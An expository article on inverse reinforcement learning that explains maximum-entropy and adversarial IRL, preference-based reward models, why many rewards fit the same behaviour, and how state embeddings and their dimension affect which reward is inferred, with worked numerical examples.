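# How design choices change the rewards that inverse reinforcement learning infers, and how to test what a learned reward encodes

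## What inverse reinforcement learning infers and where its designers make choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses a record of an agent's behaviour to infer the reward that the agent seeks. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward, a rule that gives a number to each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Engineers use IRL when people can perform a task more easily than they can specify it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives helicopter flight as an early success. An algorithm inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features, and reinforcement learning then used the inferred reward to teach a remotely controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

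The inferred reward depends on the observed behaviour and on the designers' choices. Designers decide how to describe a situation in numbers, what kind of function the reward can be, and how far ahead to assume the agent looks. Two teams with the same recordings can make different choices and infer different rewards.

### The decision problem and its inverse

Most IRL methods describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes a given action in a given state. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modeled the roads around Pittsburgh as an MDP with over 300,000 states, each a road segment,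 and 900,000 actions, each a move from one segment to the next.

A reward function gives a number to each state, to each action in a state, or to each transition. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count in the total:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one when γ = 0.9, and about 90% as much when γ = 0.99. An optimal policy has the highest expected total discounted reward.

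Demonstrations are recorded behaviour, usually sequences of states and actions. For their demonstrations, Ziebart and colleagues started with GPS traces of roughly 13,000 trips by 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, then discarded the short, cyclic and noisy trips.

The IRL problem is to find the reward function that best explains the demonstrations, given the MDP without its reward. The difficulty is in defining "best explains". Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes useless ones, such as a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal.

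The algorithm in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, but it may not recover that reward. Such a policy is enough for someone who wants a working helicopter, but not for someone who wants to know what the pilot values.

### Maximum-entropy IRL step by step

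The approach that Ziebart and colleagues proposed has since become the standard one. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call its later form, maximum causal entropy IRL, the most popular formulation of the problem. Their derivation starts from a linear reward, the same assumption that Abbeel and Ng made:

r(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + … + θₖφₖ(s, a)

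Each φ is a feature, a measurable property of taking action a in state s, and each θ is the weight on that feature. The taxi study had 22 features, which measured the miles a route covers on each category of road and the number of turns of each kind. The feature expectations of a policy are the average discounted totals of each feature along its trajectories. Because the reward is linear, a policy's expected reward is the weighted sum of its feature expectations. A policy that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations therefore has the same expected reward as the demonstrator, whatever the demonstrator's true weights are.

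Many policies can achieve that match. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most random of them, on the ground that any less random choice would express a preference for which the demonstrations give no evidence. Solving this constrained problem brings in one Lagrange multiplier per feature, a price on failing to match it, and these multipliers turn out to act as the reward weights θ. The solution has the following form, where s′ is the next state:

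Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average of V(s′))

V(s) = log of the sum over actions of exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q is the value of taking an action and continuing from there. V is a smoothed maximum of the available Q values, whereas ordinary planning would use the largest one. The policy is therefore called soft-optimal. It makes better actions exponentially more likely but still sometimes takes worse ones. Allowing for worse actions matters with human data because people rarely behave optimally in complex tasks.

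If a state has two actions with soft values Q of 1 and 0, then V = log(e + 1) ≈ 1.313, and the agent chooses the better action with probability exp(1 − 1.313) ≈ 0.73. Values of 11 and 10 give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between them. Doubling the original values to 2 and 0 raises the probability to 0.88, so in this model the scale of the rewards reflects how consistently the agent chooses.

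Fitting the reward means choosing θ so that the demonstrated actions become as probable as possible. The quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood, the average over demonstrations of the discounted sum of log π(a | s). Its gradient, the direction in which to move the weights, is short:

gradient = demonstrator's feature expectations − model's feature expectations

If the taxi drivers cover more interstate miles than the current model predicts, the algorithm raises the weight on interstate miles. On each iteration, it computes the soft-optimal policy for the current weights, runs that policy forward to obtain its feature expectations, and updates the weights along the gradient. It repeats this until the policy's feature expectations match the drivers' feature averages.

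Suppose there is one decision between two actions and one feature, equal to 1 for action A and 0 for action B, so that the weight θ is the difference in value between them. At θ = 1, the model chooses A with probability 0.73. If the demonstrator chose A in 90 cases out of 100, the gradient is 0.90 − 0.73 = 0.17, so θ rises. It stops rising at log 9, about 2.2, where the model also chooses A 90% of the time. If the demonstrator chose A every time, no finite θ is large enough to match this, and the weight keeps growing until the optimiser halts or a penalty on large weights holds it back. The designer's choice of stopping rule or penalty then determines the size of the weight, and the demonstrations determine only its sign.

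Ziebart and colleagues interpreted their learned weights as drivers' preferences. They converted the weights to seconds of driving time and reported a penalty for each kind of turn and road, plus a fixed 1.4 seconds for every segment, which counts against routes made of many short roads. The reliability of this interpretation depends on how the weights would have changed under other design choices.

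### Neural networks and discriminators

A weighted sum of chosen features cannot express a reward in which the features interact, such as a liking for fast roads only when they are quiet. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the sum with a neural network that maps a state's features to its reward. The training signal hardly changes. For each state, the algorithm computes how often the demonstrator visits it minus how often the current model does, then backpropagates this difference through the network. This pushes up the reward of states that the demonstrator visits more often than the model does. The original method is the special case of a network with a single linear output.

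Wulfmeier and colleagues write that the choice of function has a "dramatic impact" on whether the algorithm can capture the relation between state features and preferences. Gleave and Toyer note that the maximum-entropy justification based on matching features no longer holds for a nonlinear reward, although the method still seems to work well in practice. In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) prove that with a linear reward, any point where the gradient is zero is a global optimum. For nonlinear rewards, they prove only that their algorithm approaches some point where the gradient is zero, so two training runs may end at different rewards.

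Both methods have to solve a planning problem each time the reward changes, which is expensive in large environments. Guided Cost Learning, a method for robot control, avoids this by estimating the model's side of the gradient from sampled trajectories, which it reweights to stand in for the soft-optimal policy. Adversarial methods go further and train a classifier, the discriminator, to tell the demonstrator's state–action pairs from those of a policy that is learning at the same time. GAIL, an early method of this kind, uses the discriminator to bring the two sets of pairs together. Adversarial IRL gives the discriminator a particular form so that a reward can be read from it:

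D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator, and f is the learned function. The policy trains on log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π, the learned function plus a bonus for randomness. If training converges, the policy equals the demonstrator's, the discriminator's best estimate is one half for every pair, and f equals the log of the demonstrator's action probabilities.

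In the earlier example, f would be about −0.31 for the better action and −1.31 for the other, which preserves the gap of 1. But f equals Q − V, and Q includes the future consequences of an action in the training environment, so f mixes what the agent seeks with how that environment works. The full version of adversarial IRL splits f into a reward part and a shaping part to separate the two. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier finding that discriminator rewards usually cannot be used for new tasks because they depend so heavily on the policy and the dynamics. They add that such training can be unstable and sensitive to its settings.

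### Learning from pairwise preferences

A close relative of IRL learns from comparisons instead of demonstrations. A person sees two pieces of behaviour and says which is better, and a reward model (the fitted function, often a neural network) learns to give the preferred piece the higher total. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the person prefers A to B with probability

exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

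where R is the total reward of each piece. Totals of 1 and 0 again give 0.73. Developers train language models on rewards of this kind under the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Demonstrations give no direct evidence about states that the demonstrator never visits. Gleave and Toyer point out that asking people for comparisons can remove this ambiguity, though it demands more mental effort from them. Preference models also make design choices easier to study. Fitting one is a classification problem that involves no planning, so an experimenter can change the embedding or the network and refit without re-solving an MDP. Evidence from preference models applies to IRL most easily when it concerns the form of the reward function. It is of little use for studying an assumed discount factor or transition rule, because the comparison formula does not depend on these in the same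 way.

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery (2026)* describes another approach related to IRL, in which models score task progress directly from observations. Unlike an IRL reward, these scores don't have to explain anyone's behaviour.

### The stages of the pipeline

An IRL system is a sequence of stages, and each stage contains a choice.

1. The state description fixes which variables the system records. The taxi study recorded road type, speed, lanes and turns, so a driver's liking for a scenic road could enter the reward only through those.
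2. The state embedding is a learned vector that replaces the raw description. The designer chooses how to train it and its length, the embedding dimension. Some systems have no separate embedding and let the first layers of the reward network do this work.
3. The reward network turns the description or embedding into a number. The choices are its inputs (state, action, next state), its form, its size and any penalty on its weights. Wulfmeier and colleagues used two hidden layers for their benchmark tasks.
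4. The model of the demonstrator links reward to behaviour. Here the designer assumes a degree of rationality, a discount factor, a horizon (how many steps the agent plans over) and a transition rule.
5. The optimiser fits the reward. Step size, random seed, stopping rule and the number of policy updates per reward update all belong here; Zeng and colleagues alternate one of each.
6. Policy training uses the inferred reward to produce behaviour, with some algorithm, for some length of time, in the original environment or a new one. Adversarial methods merge this stage with the fitting.
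7. Evaluation measures the result, and the designer chooses whether to compare rewards, policies or the values that policies achieve.

A choice at the fourth stage can change the inferred reward even when every other stage stays fixed. Ziebart and colleagues describe three routes with equal reward between the same two places, where two of the routes share their opening stretch. Maximum-entropy IRL gives each route a probability of one third. A rival model, in which the driver weighs each turn by the single best route beyond it, gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each. If drivers use each route a third of the time, maximum-entropy IRL infers equal rewards, while the rival model infers from the same behavior that the separate route's reward is lower by log 2, about 0.69.

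The two models performed similarly on held-out trips. The maximum-entropy model's predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the real routes, compared with 77.7% for the lowest-cost routes under the other model's weights. This comparison measures only the overlap between routes, not how much the two sets of learned costs differ.

Choosing a measure at the seventh stage is difficult. Arora and Doshi argue that comparing two reward functions number by number is not very useful, because rescaling a reward or adding a constant doesn't change the optimal policy. Comparing policies state by state can understate serious errors, because a disagreement in one state may ruin the task but barely change the score. Arora and Doshi favour comparing the values that the two policies achieve under the true reward, which is possible only when someone knows that reward.

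Good behaviour can also come from a reward that encodes almost nothing about the task. Gleave and Toyer cite a finding by Kostrikov and colleagues about Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. An episode ends when the robot falls, so a constant positive reward for every step before the end is enough to produce competent-looking hopping.

### Two questions, and why stability comes first

To test whether a design choice changes the inferred reward, a researcher varies the choice, refits the reward on the same demonstrations and compares the results. A researcher who wants to know which features a given reward uses instead keeps that fitted reward fixed and examines it. Ablation (removing or replacing one part of a system to measure what depends on it) can serve either purpose, and the two uses are easy to confuse.

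Suppose the taxi model has features for road type and number of lanes. Setting the lane feature to zero in the finished model may change its costs a great deal, which would show that this model relies on lanes. Deleting the feature and refitting may barely change the predicted routes, because interstates tend to have many lanes and the weights on road type can make up for the missing feature. That would show that a model can do without the lane feature, which is consistent with the first result.

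Anyone who wants to read the reward as an account of what the agent seeks has to answer the question about stability first. Two fits to the same trips, one with an embedding of 32 numbers and one with 256, could predict routes equally well even though one reward ranks quiet roads above fast ones and the other does the reverse. The drivers are the same in both fits, so at least one ranking would be wrong about them, and the trips alone would not show which. An ablation of either reward would describe that reward accurately but could still mislead readers about the drivers.

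Some differences between fits are harmless, such as potential shaping, which changes a reward's values but leaves the optimal policy the same. More data may not remove the harmful differences, because, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress, the reward is not identifiable even from perfect information about optimal behaviour. A good fit therefore does not show that the inferred reward is stable, and researchers have to test for stability separately. Passing this test is necessary but does not prove the reward correct, since fits that all lack the same variable can all give weight to the same wrong feature.

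## Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

An agent moves through three states, from A to B to C. It earns nothing on entering B and a reward of 1 on entering C. With a discount factor of 0.9, its return (total discounted reward) from A is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the two rewards are changed to 4.5 and −4, the return from A is still 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9. A reader would conclude from the original rewards that the agent wants to reach C, but from the new ones that it values B highly and dislikes moving on.

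### Potential shaping

The new rewards come from the original ones by potential shaping. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, with 0 for any state that ends the episode. Then change the reward for each transition from s to s′:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the chain, the potentials of A, B and C are 0, 5 and 0. The reward for entering B becomes 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the reward for entering C becomes 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4. Entering B adds its potential and leaving B subtracts it, and after discounting the two amounts cancel. Only the potential of the starting state remains, so every course of action from a given state loses the same amount and the best course of action doesn't change.

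Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that any other change, except multiplying the reward by a positive constant, can lead to a worse policy unless one assumes more about the environment. They traced some well-known faults in hand-written bonuses to rewards that do not come from a potential. For example, a bonus of 4.5 for entering B, with no penalty for leaving it, could reward an agent for walking in and out of B forever.

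### What the demonstrator's choices determine

An observer can learn nothing about the reward from behaviour in this chain, because the agent has no choices. Suppose that at A it can also end the trip for a reward of 0.1. Going on is worth 0.9 under either set of step rewards, so a perfectly optimal agent always goes on. The observer learns only that going on is worth more than 0.1. Any reward above about 0.11 for entering C would produce the same behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, an optimal policy that uses all the best actions determines which actions are best in each state, and nothing more about the reward.

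Maximum-entropy IRL assumes a soft-optimal agent, whose choices reveal more because their frequency depends on how much the options differ in value. This agent would go on with probability 0.69. An observer who knows how random the agent is can calculate from that probability that the two options differ by 0.8. The difference is also 0.8 under the shaped reward, so the observer still can't tell whether the agent has the original reward or the shaped one.

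For maximum-entropy policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that the policy determines the reward up to two kinds of change. One is potential shaping, and the other moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the average the same. For example, if an action leads to two states with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 fit the behaviour as well as rewards of 10 and −8.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for every reward on states and actions that fits a soft-optimal policy π. Choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then

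r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v(s′))

is the only reward that produces π with v as its value function. Here λ sets how random the agent is, and it equals 1 in the formulas of the previous section. An environment with 10 states and 5 actions has 50 rewards to find. The policy supplies 40 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 10 free numbers, one for each state.

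Setting v to zero everywhere gives r = λ log π. Under this reward, the agent chooses each action only for its immediate payoff. Every soft-optimal policy can therefore be explained exactly as the behaviour of a short-sighted agent. The simple form of adversarial IRL learns the same function when its discriminator converges.

These theorems assume unlimited data and a correct model of the demonstrator. Real demonstrations miss many states, and a wrong discount factor or rationality assumption adds further errors. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal, rewards are unconstrained only on transitions it cannot reach. If it is optimal, rewards are also nearly unconstrained in states it could reach but never visits, as long as those rewards do not make leaving its usual path worthwhile.

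Pairwise comparisons can remove much of this ambiguity, but the length of the fragments compared matters. Skalse and colleagues consider people who compare fragments of any length, including a single step against an empty fragment, and who choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities. With unlimited comparisons, these choices determine the reward of every possible transition. A person who judged by the shaped chain reward would prefer the step into B to the empty fragment 99% of the time, compared with 50% under the original reward. Comparisons of complete trajectories from the start leave open any shaping that gives all starting states the same potential. The result for fragments also depends on people making errors in exactly the assumed pattern. Comparisons without errors would show only which fragment is better, not by how much.

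### When equivalent rewards lead to different behaviour

The choice between equivalent rewards is largely unimportant for an engineer who wants to reproduce behaviour in the same environment, because those rewards give the same policy. Skalse and colleagues find that, in a fixed environment, demonstrations from either optimal or soft-optimal agents contain enough information to compute an optimal policy.

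The original and shaped rewards can lead to different behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose the road out of A collapses, so that an agent that sets off reaches a dead end and the trip finishes with no further reward. Because the designer stored the reward by state and action, setting off from A still earns 0 under the original reward and 4.5 under the shaped one. An agent that retrains on the original reward ends the trip at A to earn 0.1, while one that retrains on the shaped reward sets off for the dead end, because 4.5 is more than 0.1.

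The shaping formula would not have caused this mistake, because it gives the new transition a reward of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. But a reward function whose only inputs are the state and the action still includes B's potential in the reward for setting off, even though that action no longer leads to B.

Making the reward depend on the next state does not solve the problem. If an action's two outcomes were equally likely and the second now occurs 90% of the time, rewards of 1 and 1 still average 1, but rewards of 10 and −8 fall from an average of 1 to −6.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for each state and action whose transition probabilities change, any average reward in the new environment can be produced by a reward function that fits the original behaviour perfectly. This is a worst case, and a fitting algorithm need not return such an extreme reward. But demonstrations from a simulator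 cannot by themselves rule one out.

Cao and colleagues connect the problem to an argument the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. People change their decision rules when their conditions change, so a pattern fitted to past decisions may not predict decisions under a new policy. Predicting those decisions requires knowing the specific rewards that people respond to.

An interpreter can misread a reward even if the environment never changes. A feature that marks entry into B has weight 0 in the original chain reward and 4.5 in the shaped one. If two researchers each ablated that feature in a different one of these rewards, they would report opposite findings about the same agent. Distance measures that ignore shaping would treat the two rewards as identical, which is reasonable for predicting the policy but does not settle whether the agent wants B.

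### What a second environment adds

If a change makes equivalent rewards produce different behaviour, an observer can use it to tell them apart. For example, if the discount factor in the chain is lowered to 0.5, setting off from A is worth 0.5 under the original reward and 4.5 + 0.5 × (−4) = 2.5 under the shaped one. A soft-optimal agent would set off 60% of the time with the original reward and 92% of the time with the shaped reward, so watching it at both discount factors rules out one of the two.

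Cao and colleagues consider two soft-optimal agents that share a reward but have different discount factors or face different transition probabilities. They prove that if the two problems differ enough, the agents' policies together determine the reward up to an added constant.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that identification is impossible if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second gives the same new reward. In the chain, for example, adding 10 to both options at A does not change the agent's behaviour at any discount factor, because the agent passes through A once and gets the 10 whatever it does. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also studies experts who share a reward but differ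 in their transition probabilities and discount factors.

Cao and colleagues tested the theorem on a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions. They gave the algorithm the exact policy and transition probabilities, which ruled out sampling error. They first fitted rewards to one policy, for a discount factor of 0.95, from six random starting points. The loss fell close to zero and the learned rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly, but they did not match the true reward. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25 and used the same six starting points, the fits recovered the true reward up to a constant. The remaining numerical error was about a tenth as large as before.

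The gap between discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25 is large, which helps the method. The method solves a system of linear equations, and Cao and colleagues warn that it can greatly amplify errors in the estimated policies if the system is close to having many solutions. This would probably happen if the two environments barely differed. It is also hard to find one demonstrator with two known discount factors. It is easier to find demonstrators whose transitions have changed, such as taxi drivers who keep working after a bridge closes, but the observer must then assume that the drivers' preferences stayed the same.

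### How the pipeline picks one reward

When the data come from a single environment, many rewards can fit them, but the algorithm must return one. Whatever determines which one it returns acts as a prior, an assumption that favours some rewards over others before the algorithm uses any data.

Assuming that the reward depends only on the state is a strong prior. Two actions in the same state then earn the same immediate reward, so a preference between them can come only from the states they lead to. The observed choices therefore determine the differences in v between those next states, which would otherwise be arbitrary. Two states are linked if the agent can reach each of them in one step from the same state. Cao and colleagues show that, in a deterministic environment, the state-only reward is determined up to a constant exactly when a series of such links connects all the states.

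The condition fails in a task that alternates between day states and night states. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward of every day state and subtracting 1 from that of every night state leaves behaviour unchanged. The restriction to state-only rewards also has a drawback, because such a reward fits a given policy only if a system with many more equations than unknowns happens to have a solution. If drivers dislike the act of turning left, for example, a state-only reward can represent that only as a dislike of places.

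**Linear features** also narrow the set of rewards that fit the behaviour, because a weighted sum of features can represent a shaped version of itself only if the shaping term is also a weighted sum of those features. The taxi model has 22 features for over 300,000 road segments, so it cannot represent the shaping terms that most potentials produce. Skalse and colleagues suggest that linear rewards may reduce ambiguity in this way, but leave the analysis to future work. Overlapping features, such as road type and number of lanes, add a separate ambiguity because a change in one weight can offset a change in another.

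**Weight penalties** pick the smallest reward by some measure, which gives the wrong rewards in the chain. Among the step rewards that keep the return from A at 0.9, a penalty on the sum of squares selects about 0.50 for entering B and 0.45 for entering C. A penalty on the sum of absolute values selects 0.9 for entering B and 0 for entering C. The true rewards are 0 and 1. Both penalties favour early rewards because later rewards are discounted more and must be larger to have the same effect on the return.

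**Initialisation** matters because shaping a reward leaves the loss unchanged. If the model stores one number per state and action, plain gradient descent never changes the shaping component of the random starting reward, so it remains at the end of training. In a neural network, that component may change because the parameters affect many states, but the starting point can still influence which fitting reward the network reaches.

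An alternative is to report the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) proposes doing this for language models by fitting a posterior distribution over reward weights (a probability for each possible reward, given the data) and using its variance to measure non-identifiability. A wide posterior is a useful warning, but a narrow one could come from the data or the prior. In directions where the data carry no information, the exact posterior is as wide as the prior the designer chose.

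### Why two runs disagree

When two runs return different rewards, the cause may lie in the problem, in the model or in the fitting. Each leaves different evidence.

| Cause | How well the runs fit | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Several rewards fit equally well | Both predict held-out actions as well as any model can | Data from a second environment, or a justified restriction on the reward; more of the same data does not help |
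| The model class lacks the true reward | Both fall short of a model that predicts actions directly | A richer reward function; more data does not help |
| Finite data, or optimisation that stopped short | Fit is worse on held-out data than on training data, or training loss differs between runs | More demonstrations in the first case, longer or better optimisation in the second |

The comparison with direct prediction requires a second model, trained to predict the demonstrator's actions from the state without a reward. If that model predicts held-out actions clearly better than both IRL runs, some assumption in the IRL model is probably wrong. For example, the reward network may be too simple, or the discount factor may be wrong.

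In a small environment, the formula from Cao and colleagues gives a more direct test. The test is to subtract one learned reward from the other and look for a function v such that the difference equals v(s) − γ × (average of v(s′)) for every state and action. Ordinary regression can fit v, with one unknown per state. If the fit is perfect, the two rewards imply the same soft-optimal policy, and non-identifiability accounts for the whole disagreement. Any remainder must come from one of the other causes.

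A researcher can help separate the effects of limited data from those of unfinished optimisation by refitting the reward on random resamples of the demonstrations and, in a separate test, on the same data with different starting points for the optimiser. Variation across resamples suggests that the data are limited. Variation across starting points is harder to interpret because non-identifiability also causes it. If longer training brings the rewards together, the earlier runs stopped too soon. The rewards will stay different, however, if a nonlinear reward has settled at a different point in each run.

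The causes can occur together, and fixing one can make another worse. For example, a larger network may be able to represent the true reward when a smaller one could not, but may also represent many more rewards that fit the behaviour.

### Rewards inferred from language models

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) looked for these effects in language models. They used a toxicity classifier as the true reward and trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text. They tried to recover the reward from the trained models' output using IRL. The learned reward was a single linear layer on top of the frozen language model's internal representation, fitted to score non-toxic text from the trained model above toxic text from the model before training.

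For the 70-million-parameter model, the recovered reward classified 84% of test sentences correctly. The researchers ran IRL for 60 epochs (training passes) and saved the reward model from each. They show eight of these reward models with an F1 score above 0.80, where F1 combines two kinds of classification error into a score from 0 to 1. The eight performed similarly but assigned rewards differently. Three mainly penalised toxic sentences, three mainly rewarded non-toxic ones, and two put more weight on overall precision. Seven reward models recovered from a poorly trained language model all had an F1 score of 0.69 and also differed from one another.

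All the rewards inferred for the well-trained model came from the output of one language model, whose training reward came from one classifier. The differences between them therefore show how much the fitting procedure left undetermined, and cannot show differences between people. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength. They suggest that the different rewards reflect different human preferences, and that a practitioner could choose among them or combine them, but the experiment gives little support for that reading.

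It is also unclear how much of the variety comes from non-identifiability, because the 60 reward models are successive stages of training and some differences may come from unfinished optimisation. The loss keeps falling as the gap between toxic and non-toxic scores widens, and only a limit on the length of the weight vector restricts the scale. Equal F1 scores are weak evidence that two rewards are equivalent, because F1 depends only on which side of a threshold each sentence falls. Two rewards could classify every sentence identically but rank the non-toxic sentences in opposite orders and train quite different language models. A cleaner test would train several reward models to convergence from different starting points, then train a language model on each and compare how the language models behave.

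## State embeddings and their dimension

In the toxicity experiment by Joselowitz and colleagues, the reward was a single linear layer on a language model's frozen representation, so it could respond only to properties of a sentence that the representation had kept. The same limit applies to any reward that works on an embedding. If φ(s) is the embedding of state s, the reward has the form

r(s) = g(φ(s))

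where g is a reward network or a weighted sum. Two states with the same embedding must have the same reward, whatever g is and however many demonstrations the designer collects.

The embedding dimension is only a rough guide to what φ keeps. Two 64-dimensional embeddings can preserve different properties of a state, depending on how the designer obtained them.

### Where embeddings come from

The oldest embeddings are lists of hand-made features, such as the 22 road and turn features in the taxi study. The designer knows what each number means, but the embedding omits anything not on the list. People can also teach features to a machine. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, asked people to guide a robot arm from a state where a feature is strong, such as directly above a laptop, to one where it is weak. A small network then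 learned, using the Bradley–Terry formula, to give earlier states on the path higher values than later ones. A path of 31 states provides 465 pairs to compare, so a few paths can be enough for a simple feature.

Reconstruction methods compress the state, keeping the information needed to rebuild it. The simplest is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which states vary most and drops the rest. Autoencoders do something similar with neural networks. These methods first discard the properties that vary least, even if the demonstrator cares about them a great deal. Bobu and colleagues mention an earlier IRL method that applied PCA to the demonstrated trajectories, which can also discard a property because the demonstrator cares about it. For example, someone who cares about keeping a cup level will keep it level, so its tilt may vary little in the demonstrations.

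Other methods embed the map of which states lead to which. *Graph-based State Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Waradpande, Kudenko and Khosla, 2020) compared several of these in mazes of 400 cells. One of them, DeepWalk, takes random walks through the maze and gives similar vectors to cells that occur close together on a walk. Another compresses each cell's list of neighbours so that a decoder can rebuild it. Both preserve the maze's layout but ignore reward. Agents could enter obstacles for a penalty of 0.3, compared with 0.01 for an ordinary move, so an obstacle and the open cell beside it could have similar vectors and very different rewards. Every embedding led to better policies than a raw picture of the grid. But the agents received the true reward, so the result does not show whether IRL could have recovered the obstacle penalty from the same vectors.

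Encoders can also learn by predicting dynamics. Some predict the next state from the current state and action, and keep whatever helps that prediction. Others infer the action from two successive states, and keep what the agent's actions change. A driver cares about the colour of a traffic light but cannot change it, so an encoder that infers actions can drop the colour without losing accuracy.

Contrastive training pulls together examples that the designer treats as similar and pushes others apart. *CoMI-IRL* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) applies it to whole trajectories. It passes each trajectory through the encoder twice, with different random units switched off, and treats the two outputs as a matching pair. The other trajectories in the batch are the contrasts. It also pulls each short segment's vector towards the vector for its whole trajectory, which probably favours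 traits that last throughout a trajectory over brief events, such as a single near-collision.

Mone and colleagues use these vectors to sort demonstrations into groups with different aims, then run IRL separately on each group. The vectors are not inputs to the reward network, so they affect the rewards by determining which demonstrations share one. They tested the method on three simulated robot tasks with three random seeds, and scored the groups and the returns of the trained policies. They did not measure how far the learned rewards were from the true ones.

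Pretrained encoders were trained on a different task and dataset, so the information they keep depends on that earlier training. A general sentence encoder might give "the mug is on the table" and "the mug is under the table" similar embeddings because the sentences share most of their words, but a reward for tidying up would need to distinguish them.

### When an embedding loses a reward feature

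Suppose a robot carries a cup across a room. Its state has three independent variables: its position x and y, and the height h of the cup, all in metres. Their variances are 9, 4 and 0.1. The true reward is

r = 0.1x − 3h

so the robot should prefer one side of the room and, above all, keep the cup low. A designer who reduces the state to two numbers with PCA keeps x and y, which account for 13 of the 13.1 units of variance, or 99.2%. This looks like an excellent compression.

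The reward's variance is 0.1² × 9 + 3² × 0.1 = 0.99. x contributes 0.09 of this, so the best linear reward on the two components explains 9.1% of the variance. A larger reward network can't do better, because x and y carry no information about h.

If the designer records height in decimetres instead, the variance of h rises from 0.1 to 10. PCA now keeps h and x and drops y. The share of state variance it keeps falls to 82.6%, while the share of reward variance that a linear reward can explain rises to 100%. The robot and its reward are the same in both cases. Designers often avoid this dependence on units by scaling every variable to the same variance. But because these three variables are independent, which one PCA drops is then arbitrary.

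A missing feature can also distort the weights on the features that remain. Suppose the designer keeps x and y but drops h, which has a correlation of 0.5 with x. In a least-squares fit to the true reward, the weight on x changes from 0.1 to about −0.06, because it now includes part of the effect of height. A reader of the fitted reward would conclude that the robot dislikes the side of the room it actually prefers. IRL fits behaviour rather than the reward itself, but it can make the same kind of error.

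One warning sign is behaviour that no reward on the available features explains well. Bobu and colleagues built a check for this into their robot. When a person pushes the arm to correct it, the robot compares the push with the most efficient push that would have produced the same change in its known features. If the person pushed much harder than necessary, the robot infers that they were probably correcting something it has no feature for, and asks them to teach it the missing feature. A probe, a small model trained to predict a known variable from the embedding, can show more directly whether the embedding retains h, but only if the designer already suspects that h matters.

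### What extra dimensions cost

A designer who worries about leaving out a feature may choose a long embedding. Suppose the robot's embedding includes a second height reading, c, which equals h in every training state. The rewards 0.1x − 3h, 0.1x − 3c and 0.1x − 1.5h − 1.5c then fit the training data equally well. A penalty on squared weights selects the last one. With ten identical height readings in total, the penalty gives each a weight of −0.3.

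The ten copies produce the same reward on the training states, but a reader who inspects the weight on h now sees a tenth of its true value. If the other nine sensors fail and read zero, the robot's incentive to keep the cup low falls to a tenth of its original strength. The copies also weaken the penalty, since the sum of squared height weights falls from 9 to 0.9. A designer who changes the embedding dimension but not the penalty setting may therefore change the penalty's effective strength.

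Real embeddings rarely contain exact copies, but they often contain variables that vary together in a small set of demonstrations. In an example from Bobu and colleagues, a person shows a robot how to keep a cup away from a laptop. If the cup also stays upright in every demonstration, a flexible reward model could learn to reward keeping it upright instead. Such coincidences become more common as the number of state variables grows.

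Extra features also make estimation harder, because the designer must estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations from a limited number of trajectories. For k features that each lie between 0 and 1, Abbeel and Ng proved that the following number of demonstrations is enough for their algorithm to return a policy within ε of the expert's value, with probability at least 1 − δ:

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) × log(2k / δ)

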